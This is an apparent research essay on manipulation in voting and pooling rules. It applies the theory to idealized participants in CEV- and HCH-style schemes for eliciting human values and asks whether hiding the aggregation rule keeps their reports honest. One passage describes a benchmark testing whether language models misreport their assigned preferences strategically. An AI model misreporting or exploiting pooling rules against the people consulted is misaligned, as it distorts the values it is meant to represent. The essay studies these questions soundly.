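Suppose five participants choose among three options by plurality, and ties go to the alphabetically first option. A single changed vote can help the person who casts it only if the first choices split two, two and one, which happens in 37 percent of profiles. Someone can gain in 23 percent of profiles, and a given participant, such as Eve, can gain in 6 percent. With 10,000 participants, someone can gain in only about 1.5 percent of profiles, because the two leading options must be almost tied. The share shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of participants, so a group a hundred times larger has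 opportunities about a tenth as often.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only one manipulable profile, so a designer might hope for a rule with far fewer opportunities than plurality. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, set a limit on that hope. Let ε measure how far a rule is from being a dictatorship or having only two possible outcomes, as the share of profiles whose outcome one would have to change to turn it into either. Let Mᵢ be the probability that a randomly chosen ranking is a profitable misreport for participant i at a random profile. Then, with three options,

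M₁ + … + Mₙ ≥ C ε⁶,

where C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the rule or on the number of participants. If the rule treats all options alike, ε² replaces ε⁶, with a different constant.

The proof uses a version of Arrow's theorem that covers rules that nearly meet its conditions. If misreports are seldom profitable, the choice between A and B can depend only a little on where participants rank C. One can then build a group ranking from pairwise comparisons that is seldom cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A). Earlier work had shown that such a ranking must be close to a dictatorship or must nearly always put the same option at the top or the bottom, so the original rule has the same defect.

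Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved a similar result for four or more options, for rules that treat options alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that condition. If a rule differs from every strategy-proof rule in at least a share ε of profiles, then with n participants and k ≥ 3 options, the share of manipulable profiles is at least

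ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶).

For five participants and three options, this lower bound is below one in 10¹⁶⁵. There are only 7,776 profiles, so a single manipulable profile already exceeds it. Mossel and Rácz did not try to make the bound tight, and its form matters more than its size. The number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of participants, n, but the manipulable share can't shrink faster than a fixed power of n unless the rule comes ever closer to a strategy-proof one. So no designer can make the manipulable share vanish exponentially fast while keeping the rule well away from dictatorship.

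The rarity of profitable misreports would still be a better defence than most against idealized reasoners, because even they can't exploit an opportunity that doesn't exist. But how rare these opportunities are depends on how the verdicts are distributed. As Friedgut and colleagues note, for any rule there is some distribution of rankings under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting. If 90 percent of participants put the same option first, one person's misreport can't change a plurality result. If reflection leaves the group evenly divided between two options, opportunities are much more common than they would be with random rankings.

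How rare manipulable profiles are also depends on the rule. When reports are numbers and the designer averages them, almost every profile is manipulable, so Eve can gain by exaggerating almost regardless of what the others report.

### Whether the search is too hard

In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed that a voting rule could be safe in practice if nobody could find the profitable misreports. They constructed a rule for which finding one is NP-hard. Bartholdi and Orlin later proved the same for the single transferable vote.

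*Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (Conitzer, Walsh and Xia, 2011) reports that under most common voting rules, including every rule that gives points by rank, a single voter who knows all the other ballots can quickly compute a profitable misreport if one exists. The only common exceptions it lists are the single transferable vote and ranked pairs, which accepts majority preferences from strongest to weakest and skips any that would contradict those already accepted.

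NP-hardness also concerns the worst cases and how the work grows with the number of options. A voter can always try every ranking. There are only 6 rankings of three options and 120 of five, so no rule can make the search difficult when there are few options. With 20 options there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need 77 years. That is too long for a voter in a real election, but a hypothetical person with unlimited time could still complete the search.

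HCH is especially well suited to such a search because no one in the tree has to do anything difficult. If each Hugh divides his list of rankings among ten copies, then eighteen levels down there are 10¹⁸ copies with two or three rankings each. Each of these copies reports the best ranking he found, and each Hugh above them compares ten answers and passes on the best.

A voter who can't search every ranking may still find a profitable misreport by guessing. The theorem of Friedgut and colleagues concerns rankings chosen at random, so it also sets a minimum on how often a random guess succeeds. Isaksson and colleagues concluded from their own result that computational hardness cannot hide manipulations completely. Friedgut and colleagues were more cautious about such results, because real votes aren't uniformly random and there may be only a few voters who ever have an opportunity they can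 find.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of language models that gives an idea of how well guessing works. The test uses 600 small generated elections under five rules: plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff (another name for the Hare method) and Copeland. Each election has five voters and three to five options. The model is given its assigned preferences, the other four ballots, the rule and the tie-break, and then submits a ballot. A program checks every ballot the model could have cast, at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approvals, to identify exactly which ones would have improved the outcome. By design, half of the elections offer a profitable misreport.

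Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues published baselines for this test but no scores for language models. In the elections where a misreport could benefit the voter, a randomly chosen ballot improved the voter's outcome 22 percent of the time.

| Rule | Success of a random ballot when some misreport pays |
|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 30% |
| Plurality | 27% |
| Copeland | 22% |
| Approval | 19% |
| Borda | 13% |

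The test also counts ballots that depart from the assigned preferences when doing so gains nothing, which a random voter casts 93 percent of the time. This helps distinguish a model that understands when a misreport would help from one that votes erratically. A short program can find the best of the 120 ballots, so for a model that can write and run code, the more interesting question is whether it chooses to misreport. The test therefore varies the instructions. One version asks for a sincere vote, one asks for the best achievable winner, one stresses honest voting, and one casts the model as an expert in voting theory.

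Computational limits could still matter for an actual AI that must predict what an idealized Eve would submit. If finding a profitable misreport takes too long a search for the AI, it may predict an honest report where the idealized Eve would misreport. The designer would then get honest reports only because the AI's predictions were imperfect, and could lose them when the AI improved.

### Not knowing what the others will report

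Not knowing the other reports is a more serious obstacle for Eve than a long calculation, because extra time doesn't tell her what Ben will submit. Conitzer and colleagues studied a voter who knows the rule but only part of the other ballots. They looked for what they call a dominating manipulation, a misreport that gives her at least as good a result as honesty whatever the hidden parts contain, and a better one in some cases.

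A participant who knows nothing about the other ballots has no profitable misreport under the Borda count or any Condorcet method. The same is true under every rule that gives points by rank, if there are at least 6(m − 2) other voters, where m is the number of options. For example, Ada's trick of moving B below C could make C win if she has misjudged which of them is the threat.

A voter can often misreport safely if she knows the current scores, but usually not if she knows only who is winning. If the scores show that her favourite is too far behind to win, she loses nothing by supporting a candidate who can.

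When a voter knows almost everything, finding a dominating manipulation becomes NP-hard for most of the rules Conitzer and colleagues considered. For Borda this is true even if each ballot hides the order of at most four pairs of options. They therefore saw limits on information as a promising way to prevent strategic voting. But according to *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016), it is easy under most rules to tell whether a ballot can make a chosen option win however the missing parts of the other ballots are filled in.

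An idealized reasoner can do the hard calculations, so only the result about complete ignorance offers much protection against misreporting. Even that result assumes a cautious voter who misreports only when it can't hurt her. A participant who maximizes her expected benefit will accept some risk, so whether she misreports depends on what she believes about the others.

### When participants expect others to resemble them

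Suppose Ada and Ben, the only participants, use the Borda count and break ties at random. Ada's true ranking is A, B, C, and she considers reporting A, C, B. She doesn't know Ben's ranking. The table gives each option's chance of winning if Ben is honest, first when Ada thinks all his possible rankings are equally likely, and then when she expects his ranking to resemble hers. In the second case, each pair of options that Ben orders differently from Ada makes his ranking half as likely.

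| What Ada expects of Ben | Her report | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any ranking, equally likely | A, B, C (honest) | 64% | 31% | 6% |
| Any ranking, equally likely | A, C, B | 64% | 6% | 31% |
| A ranking like hers | A, B, C (honest) | 78% | 21% | 2% |
| A ranking like hers | A, C, B | 84% | 3% | 13% |

If Ada has no idea what Ben thinks, she should report honestly, because misreporting would leave A's chance the same and swap the chances of B and C, which she would dislike. If Ben probably thinks like her, B is the most likely rival to A, and ranking B lower in her report helps A. In that case, if A is worth 1 to her and C is worth 0, she gains by misreporting whenever B is worth less than about 0.36.

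Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility is weaker than strategy-proofness. It requires only that honesty be best on average for a participant, given her beliefs and assuming the others are honest, whatever utilities fit her ranking. Majumdar and Sen (2004), in *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules*, showed that many rules meet this standard when participants think all rankings equally likely. But for almost any other beliefs under which a participant's own verdict tells her nothing about anyone else's, only dictatorship meets it.

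Two possible versions of Ada show why. One ranks the options A, B, C and the other ranks them A, C, B, but both care almost exclusively about getting A. If they have the same beliefs about Ben, the same report is best for both, so at least one of them will misreport unless their truthful reports give A exactly the same chance. The chances are equal when their beliefs about Ben are uniform, but even the slightest suspicion that he prefers B to C makes them unequal.

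When participants treat their own verdicts as evidence about the others' verdicts, the two Adas have different beliefs, so honesty can be best for both. Bhargava, Majumdar and Sen (2015), in *Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs*, defined one form of such beliefs. Ada thinks it more likely that all the others share her top option than that they all favour any other particular option, and the same holds for her top two, her top three and so on. They proved that under a large class of rules, including ones that award points by rank, honesty is best for some beliefs of this kind and for all beliefs close enough to those. Bose and Roy (2022), in *Correction to “Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs”*, found a counterexample to another of the theorems, about which rules can qualify, and supplied a new condition.

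For similar participants, correlated beliefs are more realistic than independent ones. If a designer runs HCH several times for the same Hugh, each Hugh has good reason to think that the others will reach conclusions like his. But the 2015 result guarantees honesty only for some correlated beliefs, and the table shows that Borda doesn't ensure honesty for others that seem natural.

In *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs*, Halpern, Li and Procaccia (2023) therefore started from natural beliefs and asked which rules reward honesty under them. They used several standard models of resemblance, including the one in the table. Under that model, Borda fails with three options and two or more participants. Plurality passes under all the models. Ada would gain by voting for B instead of A only if B were the stronger contender, but if she expects others to resemble her, she thinks A is more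 likely to be in contention. Among rules that give points by rank, only plurality passes with three options and a large enough group, unless the resemblance is extremely weak.

This is an unexpected advantage for plurality, which handles near-identical options badly. The advantage doesn't extend to every form of resemblance, since Majumdar and Sen (2021), in *Robust incentive compatibility of voting rules with positively correlated beliefs*, proved that an efficient rule that rewards honesty under every belief in a broad positively correlated class must be dictatorial. It also doesn't hold if Eve has concluded that her favourite is a minority view, because plurality then gives her the familiar reason to support a more popular second choice.

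### What an idealized participant would know

These results depend on a participant not knowing the actual reports. If the extrapolated Eve knows everything the AI knows, and the AI can predict the reports, her uncertainty disappears and the original impossibility theorem applies again. To keep her uncertain, a designer would have to withhold the other participants' verdicts, which is less to hide than the pooling rule.

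A participant who is unsure what the others will report may still have reason to misreport. Bakhtiari, van Ditmarsch and Saffidine (2018), in *How does uncertainty about other voters determine a strategic vote?*, point out that a voter can know that some misreport would help without knowing which. Suppose Eve ranks four options D, C, B, A, from best to worst, under plurality. Two of the other four participants name A, and the other two both name B or both name C, but she doesn't know which. If she honestly names D, A wins on the alphabetical tie-break. If she names B or C instead, she might get a better result, and if she guesses wrong, A still wins.

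Participants can also know everyone's verdict without knowing what everyone will report. In the Borda example with five participants, Ada gains by misreporting if Ben and Cleo are honest, but her misreport can backfire if they both do the same. Even if she knows all five verdicts, she may not know whether to misreport, because that depends on what Ben and Cleo decide, and they face the same question about her. Idealized reasoners still face this difficulty. It makes misreporting riskier, but it doesn't assure Ada that honesty is better.

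Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured how much a voter can gain from limited knowledge when the others do vote honestly. They trained over 100,000 neural networks, of 26 sizes, to choose ballots in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. Each network received its voter's utilities and one of six kinds of information:

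- each candidate's number of first-place votes;
- the order of the candidates by first-place votes;
- the margin in every two-way contest;
- the order of those margins by size;
- the winner of every two-way contest;
- the candidate or candidates who would win if everyone were honest.

Holliday and colleagues trained the networks on examples labelled with the best ballots, then measured how much the networks gained on average over honest voting, as a share of the distance between the voter's best and worst candidates. They compared this with the gain of an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot and always picks the best reply. They generated preferences in three ways: at random, by placing voters and candidates on a two-dimensional map, and by scattering rankings around a common one.

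| Voting method | How the networks fared |
|---|---|
| Borda and plurality | High gains, even from knowing only who wins each two-way contest |
| Black's method (the Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise Borda) | High gains, apparently because of its use of Borda |
| Instant runoff | Low gains, although an ideal manipulator does well against it |
| Minimax (the candidate whose worst two-way defeat is smallest) | Low gains, and none with preferences from the map |
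| Split Cycle (ignores the weakest majority in each cycle, then picks the unbeaten) | Low gains, and none with preferences from the map |
| Nanson | Some gains with two of the three kinds of preferences |
| Stable Voting (a refinement of Split Cycle) | Very low gains with 11 voters, higher with 10 |

Nanson is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow, yet networks still learned to gain by misreporting under it. Networks given only the winners of the two-way contests achieved some gain under all eight methods, except with preferences from the map. First-place totals were much less useful. With six candidates, they allowed networks to gain by misreporting under plurality and perhaps marginally under Borda.

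A designer of idealized reasoners should pay more attention to the ideal manipulator than to the networks. Instant runoff resisted the networks mainly because profitable misreports are hard to recognize from limited information, and a more capable and better informed participant would recognize them. Minimax and Split Cycle look safer because an ideal manipulator gains less against them than against instant runoff. As the number of candidates rose from three to six, the ideal manipulator gained more, and the networks captured a shrinking fraction of that gain.

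### Large groups and blocs of copies

One report among thousands rarely changes the outcome, which suggests that a designer could make honesty nearly optimal by consulting more people. Azevedo and Budish (2019) made this idea precise for markets in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*. A procedure is strategy-proof in the large if, for any margin, however small, the expected payoff from honesty is within that margin of the best report's once there are enough participants. They calculate this payoff before a participant learns the others' reports, assuming that those reports are drawn independently from a distribution that gives every possible report some chance.

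Adding participants doesn't remove the incentive to misreport in every procedure. In an auction where each winner pays her own bid, a bidder gains by bidding less than an item is worth to her, however many rivals she has. If all winners pay one common price and she is too small to affect it, she has almost no reason to underbid. Azevedo and Budish offer their standard as a second best for designers who can't achieve exact strategy-proofness.

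The average meets this standard, but Eve can still distort it. By submitting 100 instead of 60, she moves the average of a thousand reports by only 0.04 points. An ordinary person might not bother, but an idealized reasoner who sees no objection to exaggerating has no reason to pass up a small gain. If everyone exaggerates, the total distortion doesn't shrink as the group grows. In Renault and Trannoy's worst case, a very large group moves the result from about 50 to 71 percent, although no single member has any noticeable influence. The stakes may also grow with the group. If the decision affects all of humanity, a change of 0.04 points might matter a great deal to someone who cares about everyone it affects.

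Azevedo and Budish's standard also assumes that participants' reports vary independently, while near-identical copies tend to vary together. In *The Impact of a Coalition*, Xia (2022) worked out how quickly coalitions gain influence. For many common voting rules and random rankings, the chance that some coalition of at most B voters can profitably misreport grows in proportion to

min(B/√n, 1).

Each additional member adds about the same amount until the coalition reaches roughly √n members, which is 100 in a group of 10,000. Beyond that, adding members hardly changes the order of magnitude.

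Xia's formula concerns whether some coalition is in the right position, so it doesn't measure the influence of a particular bloc. But the same arithmetic explains why a modest bloc can matter. If 10,000 participants choose at random among three options under plurality, the leader finishes about 49 votes ahead of the runner-up on average. A hundred copies of Eve whose favourite has come third could often decide the outcome by switching together to the runner-up. They couldn't if the leader were a thousand votes ahead, so a bloc of this size is dangerous mainly when the rest of the group is closely divided.

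Copies who reason alike can reach the same decision without communicating, whereas ordinary voters need to organize before they can act as a bloc, and some may drop out or change their minds. For manipulation, copies are therefore more like one participant with many votes than many participants. Under plurality, 10,000 participants divided into five blocs of 2,000 identical copies have the same opportunities to misreport profitably as five individuals. If the blocs' rankings are random, one of the blocs can profitably misreport in 23 percent of profiles, compared with about 1.5 percent for individuals among 10,000 independent people.

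## Whether ignorance of the rule could be kept, and what it would cost

A hundred copies of Eve might decide a plurality vote by switching together to the runner-up, but only if they know that the vote is by plurality. Shielding them from the rule would therefore prevent strategic misreporting by the whole bloc as easily as by a single participant. But idealized reasoners are meant to know more than ordinary people do, and a shielded one would know less than an ordinary voter about what happens to her answer.

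### Full information and a deliberate gap

On a full-information account of value, what is good for a person depends on what he would want if he knew all the relevant facts. In Peter Railton's well-known 1986 version, which crazy88 and a co-author discuss in a LessWrong post, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of reasoning. The informed self acts as an adviser because its own wishes may be no use to the actual person. Someone who already knows when every film starts doesn't want to look up the times, but would advise an uninformed self to do so.

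Taken literally, Railton's standard rules out shielding. If Eve is fully informed about her circumstances, she knows that she is one of five participants and that the designer will average their reports. CEV also rules out shielding, because Arbital describes the extrapolated people as knowing everything the AI knows, and an AI that pools reports knows how it pools them. CEV as Yudkowsky describes it doesn't use reports, so the conflict arises only in variants that do. For instance, crazy88 and the co-author suggest working out one person's extrapolated volition by simulating many versions of her, who then vote and trade with each other.

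A defender of shielding can reply that facts about the procedure aren't relevant to the question. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives this reply some support. He argues that a theory that bases a person's good on her desires should look at her informed desires because information gives her a more accurate idea of what each option would be like. He compares this to testing which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might vary the order of the flavours and have her cleanse her palate between them, so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the same flavour every time. Such a test can also be double-blind. By this reasoning, Eve needs to know what a 60 percent share would do for future people and what people now would give up for it. She learns nothing about either from knowing that her figure will be averaged with four others.

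In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith considers a reason for full information that is less favourable to shielding. A fully informed person has nothing left to learn from the world that could give her reason to hesitate, whereas a shielded Eve still has such things to learn. He also asks what determines which information is relevant. If the designer decides, she could withhold any fact that would move the answers in a direction she dislikes.

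One safeguard would be to withhold a fact only if learning it would change participants' reports but not their verdicts. The averaging rule could usually be withheld, because Eve concludes 60 whether or not she knows about it. The history of past famines could not, because it might change her verdict. The averaging rule could not be withheld either if the question were how an AI should treat people who disagree, because an AI that secretly averages their answers is an example of what Eve has to judge.

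Some critics of full-information accounts unintentionally help the defender. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that the approach is unworkable because a person can appreciate some lives only by living them, and living one may leave her unable to judge another fairly. The most plausible remedy he found was for the idealized person to live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. He doubted that she would then judge well or stay sane.

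The philosopher Connie Rosati raised two further objections, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review. One is that a person may not care what an adviser so different from her wants for her. The other is that an adviser who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness would have no settled personality on which to base a preference for either.

If Sobel and Rosati are right, nobody can be fully informed, so every designer has to choose what the idealized person won't know. Norlin points out that Rosati's objections leave room for accounts on which the person knows only as much as she can. Like shielding, the amnesia in Sobel's model is meant to stop one piece of knowledge from distorting a judgment about something else. But his idealized person recovers her memories before she gives her verdict, while a shielded participant has to stay ignorant until she has submitted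 hers.

How serious the conflict is also depends on what the idealization is for. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, a theory that defines what is good for someone has to give the right answer in every case, while an AI that uses idealization to find out what people value needs only reasonable accuracy. If a gap in the participants' knowledge makes their answers more accurate, it suits the second purpose, much as blinding suits a drug trial. Someone offering a definition has to explain why the gap belongs in the ideal, although she can more easily keep the participants ignorant.

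### What a participant could work out

A philosopher can stipulate Eve's ignorance by defining the right share in terms of what she would answer if she believed that nobody else was answering, just as Newberry and Ord stipulate what their delegates believe. An AI that actually simulates Eve, however, needs her to stay ignorant for as long as she is thinking, which could be a very long time.

A philosopher who defines Eve as ignorant of the rule must also take away the many clues to it, because if she had them all and never drew the obvious conclusion, she would be making the kind of error that Railton's standard excludes. Eve remembers an ordinary life and now finds that she has centuries to think, so she can guess that someone has idealized her. If she has read about CEV, she knows that designers have reasons of fairness to consult more than one person. The request for a single number between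 0 and 100 is another clue, since numbers are easy to pool.

Voters can sometimes infer the voting method from the designer's decision to keep it secret. Holliday and Pacuit give an example with three candidates and six voters, who know only that the method is either the Borda count or the Hare method. The voters have fewer opportunities for a safe misreport than if they knew the method was Borda, but more than if they knew it was Hare. A designer who wants to reduce misreporting therefore has a reason to hide the method only if it is Borda, and a sophisticated voter can work this out. Holliday and Pacuit conclude that a designer facing such voters should leave them unsure between two methods only when this reduces misreporting under both. They found such pairs of methods with six voters but none with seven.

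The same inference works for the average. Suppose Eve starts out thinking it equally likely that the designer will average the reports or adopt the report of one participant drawn at random. A designer who plans to average has a strong reason to hide it. One who plans a random draw has little reason to, because honesty pays under that rule even when everyone knows about it. If Eve thinks that the first designer would always keep the rule secret and the second would do so a quarter of the time, the secrecy alone makes her 80 percent confident that the rule is the average:

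(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8.

Designers could remove this clue by agreeing to keep every rule secret, including rules that don't need secrecy. Suspicion is harder to avoid when the designer announces a false rule, because Eve has to believe the designer might use it. Even though the designer would never have to apply the announced rule, an absurd one would make an idealized Eve suspicious. She would wonder, for example, why anyone would let a random draw permanently settle what an AI does.

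### What an 80 percent guess is worth

Suppose Eve's verdict is 60, she is 80 percent confident that the rule is the average, and she expects the other four to submit 0, 10, 50 and 55. If she is right about the rule, submitting 100 instead of 60 brings the result 8 points closer to her verdict. Whether she should submit 100 depends on what she thinks the rule is if it isn't the average.

| What Eve thinks happens if the rule isn't the average | Effect of submitting 100 in that case | Expected effect overall |
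|---|---|---|
| The designer takes the median | None, since the result is 50 either way | 6.4 points closer to 60 |
| The designer adopts one of the five reports at random | A one in five chance that the result is 40 points too high | 4.8 points closer |
| Eve's answer alone decides | The result is 40 points too high | 1.6 points further away |

If the alternative is the median, exaggerating leaves Eve no worse off, so she will exaggerate if she even slightly suspects that the rule is the average. If the alternative is a random draw, she exaggerates once she thinks the average is more likely than not. The size of the group doesn't matter, because a larger group reduces her report's effect on the average and its chance of being drawn by the same factor.

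Eve's belief that she may be answering alone protects the designer much better. Let p be her confidence that the designer averages n reports. Each point of exaggeration then brings the result closer by p/n on average and costs her 1 − p, so she exaggerates only if

p > n/(n + 1).

With five participants she has to be more than 83 percent confident, and with a hundred, more than 99 percent. A designer who can't prevent every suspicion should therefore try to hide the pooling as well as the rule.

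These figures assume that each point of distance matters equally to Eve. If her loss instead grows with the square of the distance, partial exaggeration can be best. At 80 percent confidence, with her answer otherwise deciding alone, she does best to submit about 77. She also needs some idea of whether the other verdicts are above or below hers, because without it she would have no reason to prefer 100 to 0. But she remembers what people thought before they were idealized, and may know whether 60 would have seemed high to them.

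A designer who can monitor the simulation might discard every run in which Eve becomes suspicious. This would select for versions of her that are less perceptive or more trusting. Suppose Eve becomes suspicious in half the runs and concludes 60, while in the other half she remains trusting and concludes 40. The designer would then record 40 as Eve's verdict, although half of her idealized versions concluded 60.

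Each Hugh in HCH might have only a day to think, which leaves him little time to become suspicious. This makes HCH look safer, but if the Hugh at the top asks his copies whether anyone else is answering the question, the whole tree can work on that question too.

### Answering without knowing what the answer is for

Even complete ignorance has a drawback, because participants who don't know the rule can't make up for its defects. In the vote on a plan that might have a hidden flaw, Eve couldn't have helped the group by misreporting if she hadn't known that the rule required a majority. Vote-splitting among delegates who misunderstand the rule is another defect that informed participants could have corrected.

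A shielded participant also can't judge how precise her answer needs to be. Suppose Eve is sure that the right share is within 10 points of 60, and could find the exact figure with another ten years of thought. An error of 10 points in her report changes the result by 2 points if the designer averages five reports, by 0.1 if he averages a hundred, and by the full 10 if her answer alone decides. Without knowing the rule, she can't tell whether the extra ten years are worthwhile. She also can't look for a compromise if she doesn't know that anyone disagrees with her.

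The designer can do much of this work herself. If shielding produces honest reports, she can choose a rule that works well with them, such as letting any two votes block a plan that might be flawed. She can tell participants how precise to be without saying why. She can ask them to rate every option and then look for a compromise in the ratings.

But the designer is an ordinary person, and she would have to foresee problems that five idealized reasoners might have noticed. She could ask other idealized reasoners, who don't answer the main question, to choose the rule. If they can predict the verdicts, though, they may choose whichever rule favours their own view.

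### Evidence from hidden and poorly understood rules

There seem to be no experiments on idealized reasoners who don't know how their answers are pooled. The closest evidence is about people who partly understand a rule or don't know exactly what it rewards.

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues studied firms that use a secret rule to decide on loans. Applicants try to learn the rule from other people's results and change whatever they think will help, for example by opening more credit card accounts. The paper's "price of opacity" is the firm's error rate when applicants respond to their guess about the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the real one.

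Their one-dimensional model shows how a small mistake about the rule can do great damage. An applicant deserves a loan if her score is at least 0, and everyone is willing to raise her score by up to 2 points to get one. A firm that expects this sets the bar at 2. If applicants know the bar, everyone who deserves a loan reaches at least 2 and gets one. If they all think the bar is 1.9, those who start below 1.9 raise their scores only that far, and the firm turns them down. About 95 percent of deserving applicants then lose their loans, if scores follow a standard bell curve. Ghalme and colleagues simulated a case of this kind and found that secrecy added about 30 percentage points to the error rate even when applicants' guesses were almost exact.

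They also used 20,222 real loan records and simulated how applicants would respond. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few other results, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few results, the secret rule rejected about half of the qualified applicants who would have succeeded under an open rule. One simulated applicant would have got a loan with her true details, but she changed them because most of her contacts had been refused, and she was then refused.

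Loan applicants differ from idealized reasoners. They want a loan whether or not they deserve one, and they can learn from other people's results, while Eve may have no earlier results to study. The firm also set its bar expecting everyone to respond to it accurately, whereas a designer who shields participants chooses a rule for honest reports. Ghalme and colleagues found cases where the "price of opacity" is negative, meaning that secrecy helps the firm, and showed that a firm that can predict applicants' guesses can allow for them. Even with idealized reasoners, though, a designer who hides the rule has to guess how participants will respond.

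Partial understanding can also be unfair to those who understand least. Until 2005, each public school in Boston offered places to children who had listed it first before considering those who had listed it second. A child who missed out on her first choice could therefore find her second choice already full. Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, describe a group of about 180 parents who met to discuss how to handle this. The group advised members either to choose a less popular school they liked as their first choice, or to list a popular school first and a safe one second. Nearly 20 percent of students listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, and 27 percent of these got no place at any school on their list.

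Pathak and Sönmez proved that in equilibrium, families who list their true preferences lose priority to families who play strategically. Their example has three schools with one place each. Suppose Ada and Ben understand the rule and Cleo lists her true preferences. Under the strategy-proof rule that replaced the old one, places are provisional until the end, so a child turned away from one school can still claim a place at another where she has higher priority.

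| Rule and behaviour | Ada gets | Ben gets | Cleo gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, all honest | Third choice | First choice | First choice |
| Old rule, Ada and Ben strategic | Second choice | First choice | Third choice |
| New rule, all honest | Second choice | Second choice | Second choice |

Ada gets a better place by listing her second choice first, but it is the place Cleo would have had. By then Ben has already taken Cleo's second choice, even though Cleo has the highest priority there. Pathak and Sönmez think their result might explain why the leader of the parents' group opposed the new rule.

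Boston's rule was public, and families were competing for separate places, while a pool of verdicts produces one outcome for everybody. But influence shifts in a similar way if only some participants work out a hidden rule. When Eve alone guesses that the rule is the average, she can exaggerate at the expense of Ada and Ben. Honest participants don't always lose, though. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, found that in large random school markets where many children share the same priority, many honest students can prefer the old Boston rule. Some groups may even gain by being honest, if others know they are honest.

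The most encouraging evidence for the defender comes from experiments in which people reported probabilities. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told participants the chance that they had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to state that chance. Under a standard reward rule, an honest report gave the best chance of winning, but only by a small margin. If the true chance was 80 percent, reporting 80 gave an 84 percent chance of winning $8, and reporting 70 gave an 83 percent chance.

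Participants who saw exactly how rewards depended on their reports often moved their answers towards 50 percent. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reported error rates above 40 percent in this group, with only 15 percent of participants consistently truthful. Participants who weren't shown how the rewards worked were the most truthful. Another group learned this gradually from feedback, and began as truthful as the uninformed group but ended no more truthful than the informed one.

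These participants had nothing to gain by misreporting, so their errors probably came from confusion or hedging, which idealized reasoners should avoid. The experiment therefore doesn't show that secrecy would stop someone who can calculate a real advantage, but it does suggest that people who don't know exactly what earns a reward tend to just answer the question. It also shows that this tendency can disappear when they learn the rewards from experience, so a designer who asks the same participants many questions shouldn't tell them the results along the way.

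### Secrecy, publicity and consent

Rawls's publicity condition requires that people living under principles of justice can know what those principles are and accept them on that basis. A rule that works only while people are ignorant of it seems to fail this condition. By contrast, the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that an act could be right if done secretly and wrong if done openly, since openness might change its effects. He added in *The Methods of Ethics* that utilitarians should keep this opinion itself fairly quiet. Bernard Williams later criticized such views as "Government House" utilitarianism, a reference to the residences of colonial governors. He objected to an elite that knows the real justification for a policy and manages everyone else through beliefs it doesn't share.

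Sidgwick's argument fits shielding well, because the designer can get the honest average of 35 only while participants don't know that she is averaging. Williams's criticism also fits, since the designer justifies the outcome by the conclusions Eve and the others reached but doesn't trust them to know how she uses those conclusions. A defender can answer that the designer trusts Eve's verdict and distrusts only Eve's choice of what to submit. Similarly, a doctor who doesn't tell patients which pill they are taking can still take their reports of pain seriously.

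The defender can also point out that the actual people, not their idealized versions, live under the outcome, and that the designer can tell them everything by publishing the rule, and the plan to hide it from the participants, before any idealization begins. Publication also serves one aim of CEV, which according to Arbital is to avoid tempting programmers to take control of the future. A programmer who alone knows the rule could change it without anyone noticing.

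The designer deceives nobody if the participants exist only in a definition, but an AI that simulates them in enough detail may be deceiving someone who matters morally. The simulations in crazy88 and the co-author's proposal raise a similar worry about responsibility towards the beings they might create.

Publishing the scheme makes it harder to keep the participants ignorant. If the actual Eve reads about it, the idealized Eve starts out with her memories, so the designer has to erase those memories or idealize Eve as she was before publication. Erasing them also means undoing whatever Eve concluded from what she read, and the more widely people discuss the scheme, the more there is to remove.

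Prior consent is a middle course between full openness and Sidgwick's secrecy. Members of a hiring committee could hardly agree to believe something false themselves, but with idealization, the actual Eve could consent to her idealized version holding the false belief.

As with CEV, people may find it easier to agree to shielding before anyone knows the verdicts. But even people who don't know what they will conclude might refuse. Suppose someone is equally likely to be any of the five participants. On average, the result is 24 points from her verdict if everyone is honest and 21 points if everyone is strategic. She has reason to consent to shielding only if large distances matter disproportionately to her, or if she wants the outcome to reflect what people actually concluded.

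The designer also has to decide what to do with people who refuse to be shielded. If she consults Eve without a shield while the other four are shielded, Eve can exaggerate, so she gains by refusing. If the designer leaves Eve out, the average falls to about 29, and Eve loses her say because she wouldn't agree to deception. A proposal that covers all of humankind also has to include young children, who can't consent.

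Once the reports are final, the designer could tell the idealized participants about the shield and ask whether they approve. If Eve says she would never have agreed to it, her objection would be hard to ignore, because the designer treats her moral verdicts as authoritative. But if her objection can cancel the result, she has a reason to object whenever she dislikes the result, whatever she thinks of the shield.
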